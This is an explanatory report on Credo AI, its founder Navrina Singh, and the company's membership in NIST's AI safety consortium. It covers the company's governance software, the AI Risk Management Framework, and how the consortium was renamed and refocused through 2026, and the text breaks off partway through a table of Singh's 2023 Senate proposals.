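# Credo AI, Navrina Singh and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

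## Who Navrina Singh is, what Credo AI does, and what NIST set up

Credo AI sells software for AI governance, meaning the policies, assessments, records and controls with which an organisation manages the risks of the AI it builds, buys or uses. Navrina Singh, an engineer who had worked at Qualcomm and Microsoft, founded the company in 2020 and is its chief executive. In February 2024 Credo AI joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, on methods for testing AI systems. The group has been called the NIST AI Consortium since May 2026.

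### Singh's career and public roles

Singh spent more than a decade at Qualcomm, which makes mobile phone chips, researching and developing wireless technology. Microsoft then recruited her to work on software and cloud computing. Kumar (2026) writes in *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association’s 2026 Luminary Award* that while there, she began to ask what responsible AI would look like. By the end of this period, she had spent nearly two decades building products in mobile technology, online software and AI, according to *Navrina Singh*, a profile from USC Marshall, the business school where she took an MBA.

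Singh founded Credo AI in March 2020. In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh, Founder and CEO, Credo AI*, given on 29 September 2022, Singh (2022) told a subcommittee of the House science committee that the company's purpose was to help organisations practise "responsible AI" on a large scale. The company uses that phrase to mean AI that performs well, treats people fairly, protects privacy, and is transparent, secure and open to audit. She gave a written statement to a Senate forum on AI on 29 November 2023, again as the head of Credo AI.

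Singh also has a separate role on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts that Congress called for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Department of Commerce appointed her as one of its first 27 members in April 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists her colleagues, who came from large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM), the AI developer Anthropic, universities, non-profits, and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office on subjects such as American competitiveness, the state of AI science, the workforce, and accountability and legal rights, but it cannot make rules. It issues its recommendations as a body, so a statement in one of its reports is not a statement by Singh, let alone Credo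 AI.

In a post on the company's website the day after the announcement, *Credo AI’s Founder and CEO Navrina Singh Appointed to the National Artificial*, Singh (2022) called the appointment an honour and "a responsibility that I am eager to accept". It is unclear whether she is still a member. According to the Department of Commerce, members serve three-year terms and the secretary of commerce may allow a second consecutive term, so a first term starting in April 2022 would have ended in April 2025. Kumar, writing in August 2026, describes her as still serving. NIST, which administers the committee, offers the names of current members only on request and lists no upcoming meetings on its July 2026 page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*.

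### What Credo AI's software does

Credo AI sells its platform as a way to fix inconsistent AI assessment within companies, according to the product's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A large company may have dozens of teams building or buying AI, and in many companies each team assesses its own work in its own way. Managers then cannot compare risks across projects, and governance staff start from scratch with each new one.

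Suppose a company wants to use a model that ranks job applicants. Someone on the recruitment team first registers the plan as a "use case", which Credo AI's glossary defines as a product, project or application that uses one or more AI models in a particular setting. That person becomes its owner and enters the region, the industry, the kind of AI and the field of application. The software then suggests risks and rules that may apply, based on these entries. A questionnaire collects details of where, how and why the company plans to use the model. The company can write its own questions and set actions that the answers trigger automatically. For instance, if the owner says the model will affect who gets an interview, the software might move the use case into the "high" risk category and add a lawyer to the list of reviewers.

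This produces a governance plan in two parts. The first lists the laws, standards and internal policies that the hiring model must comply with. Credo AI supplies many of these as "Policy Packs", which break each law, standard or company policy into requirements that staff can check one by one. The second part lists things that could go wrong, which Credo AI calls risk scenarios. The glossary's example, that the system "may be biased against underrepresented groups", fits hiring well. Each scenario has an inherent risk, which is the level before any safeguards, and a residual risk, which is the level that remains once the company has put them in place.

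Someone has to test a model to know how large its risk of bias is, and Singh explained two main ways to do this in her House testimony. The first, parity of outcomes, compares how often the model gives a benefit to different groups. In an invented example, a model recommends 30 of every 100 white men who apply and 18 of every 100 Black women. The second rate is only 60 per cent of the first, and the company would have to explain the gap. The second test, parity of performance, compares how accurate the model is for each group. In hiring, that could mean checking whether the model passes over women more often than men among applicants who would have done the job well.

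A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, and which test matters depends on the use. Singh compared a system that predicts whether people will repay a loan with one that looks for tumours in CT scans. She wanted the loan system to produce roughly equal outcomes across groups. The cancer system should instead be equally accurate for everyone, because equal outcomes would be the wrong goal if a disease is more common in one group. Registration comes first in the software because the company has to record what the model is for before anyone can tell which measurement to take.

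Next the company chooses its safeguards, or "mitigation controls", and records them. For the hiring model, these might include a new test every quarter and a rule that a recruiter reads each application the model ranks low. Staff upload evidence that each control is in place. Some of this work can be automated. In 2022 Credo AI offered an open-source tool, Credo AI Lens, that tested models and data sets against a Policy Pack's requirements and helped generate the documents. The platform logs every action and change. The company's assigned reviewers then approve the plan, ask for changes or reject it, and a rejection stops the use case from going ahead.

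At the end, the software produces a risk report, which lists the hiring model's risks and what the company has done about each, and a compliance report, which describes how well the model meets the rules that apply to it. People at the company still decide whether to use the model, relying on evidence that their own colleagues have mostly supplied. Singh told the subcommittee that a single snapshot cannot show that a system is responsible and that evaluation has to continue while the system is in use.

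Singh (2023) told the Senate forum in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* that Credo AI's customers range from the world's largest corporations to small and medium-sized businesses. The company has since expanded its product and now advertises an inventory that covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and a search function for "shadow AI" (AI that employees use without registering it). It also sells advice, according to *Enterprise AI Governance*, its listing on Microsoft's online marketplace.

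### NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST develops measurements and technical standards and does the research behind them. It describes itself as "a non-regulatory agency", so it can't fine the company in the example or order it to stop using its hiring model, as a regulator could. NIST publishes guidance and test methods, and companies, standards bodies and other parts of government decide what to do with them.

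Its main guide to the risks of AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed the agency to write it. The work took 18 months and drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. Use of the framework is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the tasks of risk management under four functions:

- *Govern* covers the organisation as a whole: its policies, who answers for what, how staff learn about AI risk, and an inventory of the AI systems in use.
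- *Map* means establishing the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the people it could harm. By the end of this step an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- *Measure* means testing the system before it goes into use and regularly afterwards. Fairness and bias are on the list of things to evaluate, along with safety, security and privacy. Where an organisation cannot measure a risk, NIST asks it to record that fact.
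- *Manage* means acting on the results, for example by adjusting the system, limiting the harm it can do or withdrawing it.

Governing applies across the other three functions, and NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. In a fact sheet on the framework, NIST (2025) gives hiring as an example of a use for which an organisation could write its own version, or "profile".

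The steps in Credo AI's software match these functions fairly closely. Registering the hiring model adds it to an inventory, the questionnaire maps its context, the bias tests measure it, and the controls manage what the tests find. Singh has also used similar language to NIST's. In September 2022, after NIST had released drafts for comment but four months before it released the final text, she described the platform as a way to "map, measure, manage, and mitigate" AI risk. In her Senate statement, she listed the framework among the rules and standards that the product helps customers comply with. For an American company that adopts the framework by choice, complying means following guidance rather than obeying a law.

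NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

The framework advises organisations to measure bias but leaves them to choose a test and decide what result is good enough. In 2022, Singh had told the House subcommittee that no clear standards yet existed for calling an AI system "fair" or "transparent". NIST made a similar point in November 2023, writing that the framework's users need better ways to evaluate and validate AI systems. The study of how to test AI systems so that the results are valid, repeatable and comparable is called measurement science. Two laboratories testing the same hiring model should reach the same answer, and that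 answer should hold for real applicants.

### Executive Order 14110, the institute and the consortium

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI and was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1 gave the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to carry out several tasks. NIST had to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, along with a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It had to start work on benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack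 a system to find its flaws, and help make test environments available.

Within days, the government set up an institute and a consortium to do the work, though Section 4.1 mentions neither. On 1 November 2023 the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that NIST would establish the US AI Safety Institute to lead the government's efforts on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". A day later NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice inviting outside organisations to help build a "new measurement science" for trustworthy AI. The notice lists nine areas of work, including guidelines that could become industry standards, benchmarks for harmful capabilities, test environments, red-teaming methods, tools for authenticating digital content, and the skills that people who work with AI need.

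The institute and the consortium are easy to confuse, because they shared a name and NIST (2023) called the consortium "a core element" of the institute. The institute was a government office inside NIST, with its own staff and with duties assigned by the Commerce Department. The consortium is a group of companies, universities, non-profits and other bodies that work with NIST, each under a research agreement with the agency. Joining the consortium does not make an organisation part of the government or its employees part of the institute's staff. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* state that individuals cannot join, so the member is Credo AI, not Singh.

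President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In a further order that month, he had his advisers on science, AI and national security review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The Risk Management Framework, which rests on an instruction from Congress, stayed in place. The institute and the consortium also continued, under new names. MeriTalk reported that the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and that NIST announced the consortium's new name on 29 May 2026. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is also adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications, as it explains on its page *Super intelligence*.

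| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The Department of Commerce appoints Singh to the first National AI Advisory Committee |
| September 2022 | Singh testifies to a House subcommittee |
| January 2023 | NIST releases the AI Risk Management Framework |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The Department of Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute, and NIST invites organisations to join the consortium |
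| 29 November 2023 | Singh gives a written statement to a Senate forum |
| February 2024 | Credo AI joins the consortium |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a revision of the framework |
| 29 May 2026 | The consortium becomes the NIST AI Consortium |
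| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 introduces the term "super intelligence" |

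## How Credo AI joined the consortium and what it offered

To join the consortium, Credo AI had to send NIST a letter, pass a light selection process and sign a contract. On 8 February 2024, the day the consortium launched, the company published an account of what it would contribute. The account has few specifics, and much of it is about one of Credo AI's products.

### From letter of interest to research agreement

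NIST opened applications with its notice in the Federal Register on 2 November 2023. An organisation that wanted to join had to send a letter of interest through a web form, by email or on paper. Besides an address and a contact person, NIST wanted answers to three questions:

1. What role or roles would the organisation play in the consortium's work?
2. What specific expertise would it bring?
3. Which products, services, data or other technical capabilities would it use?

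NIST told applicants to leave out proprietary information and warned that it would not treat anything they sent as proprietary. It then selected from the complete letters on a "first come, first served" basis. If it was unclear whether a letter met the requirements or fitted the project's aims, NIST could ask the applicant questions.

Each organisation that NIST selected had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a standard contract under which a federal laboratory does research with an outside partner. The law that NIST cites for these agreements lets a laboratory share staff, equipment and facilities with its partner but not pay it. Members paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. The agreement commits members to working with NIST's staff and one another, and sets the rules on intellectual property. NIST could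 make a separate arrangement with bodies that cannot legally sign a CRADA. Since the consortium's name changed in 2026, NIST may also ask existing members to sign amendments.

In its first call for members, NIST asked for letters by 2 December 2023, but it went on accepting them until 15 January 2024. It received more than 600, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), where the start of the period is misprinted as 2 November 2024 instead of 2023. Credo AI presumably applied during those eleven weeks.

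### What NIST wanted from members

NIST expected each member to bring technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas. Some relate to testing AI systems, such as red-teaming, fairness, explainability (showing why a system produced a result) and metrology (the science of measurement). Others are further from computer science, such as economic analysis and psychometrics (measuring people's abilities and attitudes). The list also includes AI governance, Credo AI's line of business.

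NIST also wanted models, data and products that could help put the AI Risk Management Framework into practice, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences. Members did not have to supply all of this. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said the consortium was open to any organisation that could contribute "through combinations of expertise, products, data and models". A small software company could therefore join by contributing its staff's expertise.

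The notice gave the consortium nine tasks:

1. Develop guidelines, tools, methods and best practices that could feed into industry standards for safe AI.
2. Develop guidance and benchmarks for finding out what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm.
3. Find ways to build security into the development of generative AI, including "dual-use" foundation models, which are powerful general-purpose models with both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses.
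4. Develop environments for testing AI and make sure they are available.
5. Develop methods and skills for red-teaming and for privacy-preserving machine learning, which trains models without exposing personal data.
6. Develop guidance and tools for authenticating digital content.
7. Set out the skills that people who work with AI need, including risk management and testing.
8. Study how people make sense of AI and use it in different settings.
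9. Develop guidance on how the organisations involved at different stages of an AI system's life depend on one another.

Much of this is work for AI developers and specialist testers. A governance company has more to offer on guidelines, workforce skills and the ways organisations depend on one another. For example, a bank that builds a customer service tool on another company's model needs to know what the developer has tested and what is left for the bank to test. Credo AI's customers face that problem regularly.

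NIST wrote that it could not guarantee that it would use every submission, or that the consortium would use the products applicants proposed.

### The first members

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 member organisations. Its early priorities came from President Biden's executive order and included red-teaming, evaluations of what AI systems can do, risk management, and watermarking, which embeds a hidden signal in AI-generated content to identify it. In her department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, Raimondo said the president wanted to "set safety standards and protect our innovation ecosystem" and that the consortium would help do both.

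The NIST list of first members includes the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as the tractor maker Deere & Company, the Cleveland Clinic, the New York Public Library and the Kansas state information technology office. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, explained this breadth in remarks for NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*. She said the work needed people with different experience and expertise, and that NIST's open way of working "helps to increase buy-in", so that more organisations put its guidance into practice. So NIST had a reason to recruit organisations that would use the guidance as well as those that could help write it.

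The list contains only organisations, so it includes Credo AI but not Singh. NIST marked five members as provisional, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, but Credo AI was not one of them.

Membership in the consortium does not show that NIST judged a company better than other applicants, although there were more than 600 letters and just over 200 members. Under the selection rule, NIST takes complete letters in the order they arrive, so an average company could get in ahead of an excellent one that applied later. The notice contains no scoring system and no plan to test applicants' products. NIST had not necessarily turned down the applicants missing from the first list, since it said that organisations that had already sent letters could still become members.

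NIST did some screening. It could decline applicants, and before work began it wanted letters that together covered "all the necessary components and capabilities". Credo AI's membership is therefore good evidence that the company applied in time, offered something relevant and accepted the terms, but it isn't evidence that the company's software works well or better than a competitor's.

Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium* names Credo AI among the "notable members", followed by the security company CrowdStrike and the Cyber Risk Institute. The three names appear consecutively, in the same order, on NIST's alphabetical list, so the reporter may have just copied part of the list.

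### Credo AI's announcement

Fuelle, Eisenberg and Gamboa (2024), not Singh, wrote Credo AI's post about joining, *Credo AI Joins New NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium*. They call the company a "full participant" and say it is continuing a "longstanding partnership" with NIST. The notice does not mention a grade called full participation, so the phrase may just mean that Credo AI was not a provisional member.

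As evidence of the partnership, they say that Credo AI contributed to the AI Risk Management Framework and took part in its official launch. The company did contribute, at least by commenting. In a submission of 15 September 2021, when NIST was still planning the framework, Credo AI (2021) argued that companies' biggest difficulty was translation between technical staff and everyone else. Compliance officers could not turn their concerns into instructions for engineers, and engineers' measurements meant little to compliance officers. The company asked NIST to cover five human decisions as well as the technical ones:

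- where to use AI at all
- what data to train it on
- which tests to apply and what result to require
- who should be on the development team
- who approves the system and answers for it

Some of this resembles the final framework, which covers a system's purpose and who is responsible for it. But many other organisations also commented, so the resemblance doesn't show whose comments influenced the framework. On 2 February 2024, six days before the consortium's launch, Credo AI also sent NIST comments on the agency's duties under the executive order. Anyone could respond, and NIST's list of respondents includes a nurses' union, a group of 20 states and several anonymous individuals. Credo AI's comments show a long-running interest in NIST's work, but calling them a "partnership" overstates them.

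Fuelle and colleagues then describe the problems they hoped the consortium could help solve. In their experience, many companies struggle to identify and manage the risks of AI, have immature governance processes and lack technical expertise in responsible AI, especially for generative AI. They give no figures for how common these problems are.

Their most specific point is about AI from outside suppliers. They write that most large companies build applications on at least one other company's system, often a general-purpose foundation model. This makes work harder for the staff who buy the system and for the developers who evaluate the finished application. Credo AI had raised the same issue in 2021, when it told NIST that companies faced "upstream risk" from their vendors' systems and data. The point fits the consortium's ninth task well. Fuelle and colleagues suggest that companies disclose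 more about their systems and manage risk clearly at every stage of development.

The post does not specify what such disclosures should contain, but Gamboa (2024) gave more detail a few months later in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*. She proposed a standard way to share model cards and data cards, which are short documents describing a model or a data set, so that a company building on someone else's model has the information it needs to test its own application. She also wanted a standard for auditing how organisations manage AI risk. Credo AI sent these comments in a separate consultation, so they illustrate its expertise but do not document its work in the consortium.

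Credo AI describes its offer to the consortium in one sentence of the announcement, where it promises to contribute its "expertise in AI governance and risk management". The table compares the whole post with the contributions NIST had asked for.

| What NIST asked for | What Credo AI's announcement contains |
|---|---|
| Expertise in AI governance | A direct offer |
| Expertise in responsible and trustworthy AI | Experience with companies that lack technical skills in this area |
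| Expertise in socio-technical methods, which study people and technology together | Support for "socio-technical evaluations", but no method |
| Expertise in testing and fairness | General remarks about evaluation, and no description of Credo AI's bias tests |
| Products that help apply the AI Risk Management Framework | A description of Credo AI's product for the framework, addressed to customers |
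| Models, data, infrastructure or meeting space | Nothing |

The match with AI governance is clear. Risk management is not named among the 17 areas, but it is the subject of the framework that the consortium was meant to support. In the post, Fuelle and colleagues do not say which employees would take part, how much time they would give or which of the nine tasks they would work on. Credo AI may have been more precise in its letter of interest, in which NIST asked it to describe its role, its expertise and the products or data it would use.

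The post is much more specific about what Credo AI sells. It says the company's Policy Pack for the NIST framework lets customers track how far their teams have adopted the framework, demonstrate compliance to their own customers and the market, and reduce their exposure to risk. It invites readers to talk to the Credo AI team about this halfway through and again at the end. Nothing in NIST's notice makes a member's product an approved way of applying the framework, and the post does not claim that it does. Still, a reader could easily take the news of membership as a recommendation of the product.

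Some of Credo AI's customers also joined the consortium. In a July 2024 press release about new funding, Credo AI named four organisations that used its software, and three of them (Mastercard, Northrop Grumman and Booz Allen Hamilton) are on the consortium's first member list. Booz Allen Hamilton had also invested in Credo AI.

### Singh's own statements

Singh does not appear to have commented publicly on Credo AI joining the consortium. The announcement does not quote her, so its claims and promises come from the company rather than from her. The July 2024 press release quotes her on the pressure companies face from new rules and public expectations, but it does not mention the consortium.

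Singh came closest to discussing the consortium in *How to make AI more responsible*, a November 2024 episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI. The host asked what the National AI Advisory Committee was discussing. Singh replied that evaluations and benchmarks were one of its main topics, and that she was "thrilled" with the work NIST and the AI Safety Institute were doing on them. She did not mention the consortium or her company's place in it.

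The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024) introduces the consortium as a companion to the institute. The list of members at the front includes Singh, with her title at Credo AI, but the text is the committee's.

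## What the consortium did, and how it changed by 2026

In 2024 the consortium worked on ways to test AI models and manage the risks of generative AI, and members presented some results that December. NIST has published a short summary of this work without saying which members did what. In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium and gave it a new focus on innovation and adoption. Credo AI is still a member, but the new membership terms strictly limit what members can say about their role.

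### The work of 2024

By the end of its first year the consortium had grown from just over 200 members to more than 290. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* divides their work into five areas:

- generative AI risk management
- synthetic content, such as images, sound or text made by AI
- evaluations
- red-teaming
- model safety and security

Members worked with scientists from the AI Safety Institute and from another NIST unit, the AI Innovation Lab. They first met in person in December 2024, at a members-only meeting at the University of Maryland. NIST gives the date as 7 December, a Saturday. *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024), an announcement from a member company that audits AI systems, gives it as 3 December, a Tuesday, which seems more likely.

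Some of them presented findings on a "voluntary reporting template" for NIST's Generative AI Profile. NIST describes the template as a way for organisations to share data and analysis about how they manage risk. President Biden's executive order had asked for the profile as a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote the profile, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, for organisations in any industry, and following it is optional.

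Suppose two banks with customer chatbots both follow the profile, but one describes its tests in a 40-page document and the other keeps a spreadsheet of known risks. A business partner who reads both would struggle to tell which bank has been more careful. The comparison would be much easier if both banks filled in the same form. NIST's summary does not include the findings, nor does it specify who would receive the completed forms or whether anyone would check them.

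The template is closer to Credo AI's business than the other projects presented at the meeting, since the company's software already produces risk and compliance reports. A common format could make those reports more useful to people outside the company that commissioned them. It could also take some business away from Credo AI if companies decided a free form from NIST was good enough.

Other members worked on how to evaluate whether foundation models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They split the problem into three parts. Capability assessment covers what a model can do, such as whether it can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Threat modelling covers who might misuse the model and at which steps they would need help. Evaluation methodology covers how to design tests that help estimate the real danger. All three matter because a model could do very well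 in a biology exam and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

The last set of results covered safeguards against deliberate misuse, especially for models "deployed as a service". Developers run such models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, so they can filter requests or close an abusive customer's account. NIST reports that members assessed the difficulties and next steps but does not list them.

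### What outsiders can check

At the launch, NIST's director praised the agency's open way of working. Two years later, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the consortium's activities as unclear because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. This slightly overstates the problem, since the summary of the December meeting is public and names three projects. But the summary lacks the detail needed to repeat a test or fill in the template.

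In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, the journalist Todd Feathers (2024) asked NIST in April 2024, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the agendas and minutes of every consortium meeting, including those of its steering committee and working groups. NIST sent him some documents with an interim reply, and MuckRock, the website that hosts the request, lists it as completed. NIST's covering messages do not describe what the documents contain. Feathers made his request about eight months before the December meeting, so the documents may not cover the results that members presented there.

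NIST does not plan to publish everything in future either. According to its application page, updated in October 2026, NIST will make the complete list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes available to members. There are good reasons to keep some of this work private. Detailed tests for biological misuse could help people who want to cause harm, and companies may discuss their failures more frankly in confidence. Those reasons are much weaker for a reporting template, which is only useful if many organisations can see it.

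This makes it very hard to judge what Credo AI has done. NIST's summary of the December meeting does not name the members who presented or those who worked on each project. These public accounts don't show whether Credo AI helped with the template, worked on something else or did very little.

### The institute's agreements with AI developers

The AI Safety Institute also had agreements, separate from the consortium, that gave the government access to AI models. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned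 to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements.

The institute made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes. These also provide for tests before release. By then the institute had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

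Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI also belong to the consortium. Membership does not commit a developer to handing over its unreleased models, so each of these companies needed a separate agreement before the government could test them. Membership also does not give Credo AI, or any other member, a role in testing another company's unreleased models.

### New names and a new purpose

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The consortium kept its old name for almost another year and seems to have been fairly quiet. FedScoop called the announcement of 29 May 2026 the first news about it in some time, and NIST expected its activities to "resume in earnest" that August. In December 2024 NIST had said it expected to take new applications in 2025, but its public call for members came in May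 2026.

With that call, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose. In 2023 NIST wanted a new measurement science for trustworthy AI. It still wants a new measurement science, but NIST (2026) now says the aim is to find techniques and metrics "to promote the development and use of AI". It also wants the consortium to help build up the field of AI evaluation, invest in science that uses AI, and encourage people to use American AI systems. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan as one reason for the change. FedScoop describes the change as part of a wider move away from safety under President Trump.

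NIST also changed the areas of expertise it asks for, from 17 in 2023 to 11 on the October 2026 application page. The newer list drops fairness, red-teaming, responsible AI and socio-technical methods, and adds security vulnerabilities. It keeps governance, testing and data documentation, so Credo AI's main business still fits, but the company's experience with bias tests matches the named areas less closely than it did in 2024.

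The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the executive order of 29 September 2026. The order made "super intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally use the term for AI far more capable than people, but in its new documents NIST uses it for the same technology it used to call AI. The application page's request for expertise in "Super Intelligence Governance" therefore refers to AI governance.

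The consortium has kept the name it received in May, but the institute has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

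The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre has not stopped publishing altogether, since NIST lists a draft guide from it that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The AP report is about the centre and its staff, so its findings may not apply to the consortium.

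### The six task groups

NIST has divided the renamed consortium's work among six task groups but has not published their member lists. The last column of the table therefore compares each group's subject with what Credo AI sells or has written about, and does not show which groups the company works in.

| Task group | What NIST wants from it | Fit with Credo AI's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing data sets, models, systems and tests | Strong |
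| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Early drafts of standards for checking AI systems | Good |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI | Some |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranking of the gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation | Some |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis | Little |
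| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared knowledge about measuring AI in these fields | None |

Documentation cards are the clearest match with what Credo AI had asked for. A company that buys a hiring model needs to know what data the developer used, which groups of applicants the developer tested it on and what the model is unsuitable for. If developers answer these questions in different formats, or leave some out, the buyer has to start again with each supplier. In 2024 Gamboa, on behalf of Credo AI, asked NIST for a standard way to share this kind of information. NIST says the templates will draw on existing practice and comments from the community. Many organisations already use such cards, so the new group is not evidence that NIST was following Credo AI's advice.

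The testing group will write "zero drafts", which are early but thorough versions of standards. NIST submits them to the private organisations that develop standards, where others can change or reject them. The drafts should help people judge whether an AI system meets its design requirements and whether it is good enough for its intended use. A hiring model could meet its requirements by ranking applicants exactly as its designers specified, but still be unfit for use because the criteria do not predict who will do the job well. Customers using Credo AI's software describe a system's purpose before they choose tests for it, and the company's experience with this could be useful to the group. The drafting also needs specialists in statistics and test design, and Credo AI's public statements about the consortium contain little about what it could offer there.

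Credo AI's work fits two other groups less closely. The annotation group supports NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, and Credo AI helps customers assess similar risks. The evaluation methods group wants views from many kinds of organisation, and Credo AI could tell it which measurements customers cannot make or do not understand.

BENGAL is a joint effort with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, and covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its name includes the word "bias", but its work is quite different from Credo AI's tests of hiring or loan models. The chemical and biological group is a restart of one from the consortium's earlier years.

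That group shows that some safety work has survived the name change, and NIST expects much of the earlier work to continue. However, none of the six groups is specifically about synthetic content or red-teaming, two of the five areas in 2024.

### Credo AI's membership and the limits on what it can say

Existing members did not have to apply again in 2026, but NIST said in its press release that they had to sign the amendment to their research agreement. By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all the original members whose agreements were still active.

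Credo AI is on the list of members that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. The list has about 190 entries, roughly 100 fewer than the membership NIST reported in December 2024. BABL AI and Booz Allen Hamilton, a customer of and investor in Credo AI, are no longer listed. NIST doesn't explain the difference. Some organisations may have left, and others may not have finished the paperwork. Credo AI's presence on the list suggests that it signed the amendment, though NIST doesn't say that it lists only members who have signed. Holistic AI, Trustible and Modulos, which sell similar software, are also listed, so membership does little to distinguish Credo AI from its competitors.

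The amended agreement contains a fixed statement that members can use in public. The statement says that the organisation is working with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science for AI, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium and "does not endorse any product or service used". Members can share NIST's own announcements on social media, but must send opinion articles and similar pieces to NIST for clearance before publication. NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" if a member's statements go beyond the agreed wording.

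Credo AI's February 2024 announcement, which claimed a partnership and included a sales pitch, would break this rule if a member published it today without clearance. The new wording protects customers better, because a company that mentions its membership must now add that NIST has not evaluated or endorsed what it sells.

The same rule makes a member's work harder to see. The fixed statement has no room for the name of a task group, the number of staff involved or anything the member has written. The agreement requires a member to name every employee who takes part, but the public list contains only organisations, so it does not show whether Singh takes part herself or leaves the work to her staff. If Credo AI says nothing about its work in the consortium, it may be doing very little or simply keeping to the agreement. Better evidence would have to come from NIST, for example in a published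 template or draft standard that credits the people who wrote it.

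## What Singh has proposed for industry and government

Singh made her most detailed policy proposals in her written statement to the Senate forum of 29 November 2023, ten weeks before Credo AI joined the consortium. She wanted industry to lead in writing standards, but also asked for mandatory reporting and a federal body with the power to regulate AI. Since 2025 she has talked more about trust and about competition with China, and does not appear to have repeated her call for a regulator.

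### The 2023 Senate statement

Singh wrote the statement as head of Credo AI and often used "we", so the proposals are both hers and her company's. In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, Singh (2022) had already asked the House subcommittee for mandatory reporting and standards suited to each use of AI. The sandboxes and the federal body were new in 2023.

| Proposal | Who would act | What it would produce |
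|---|---|---|
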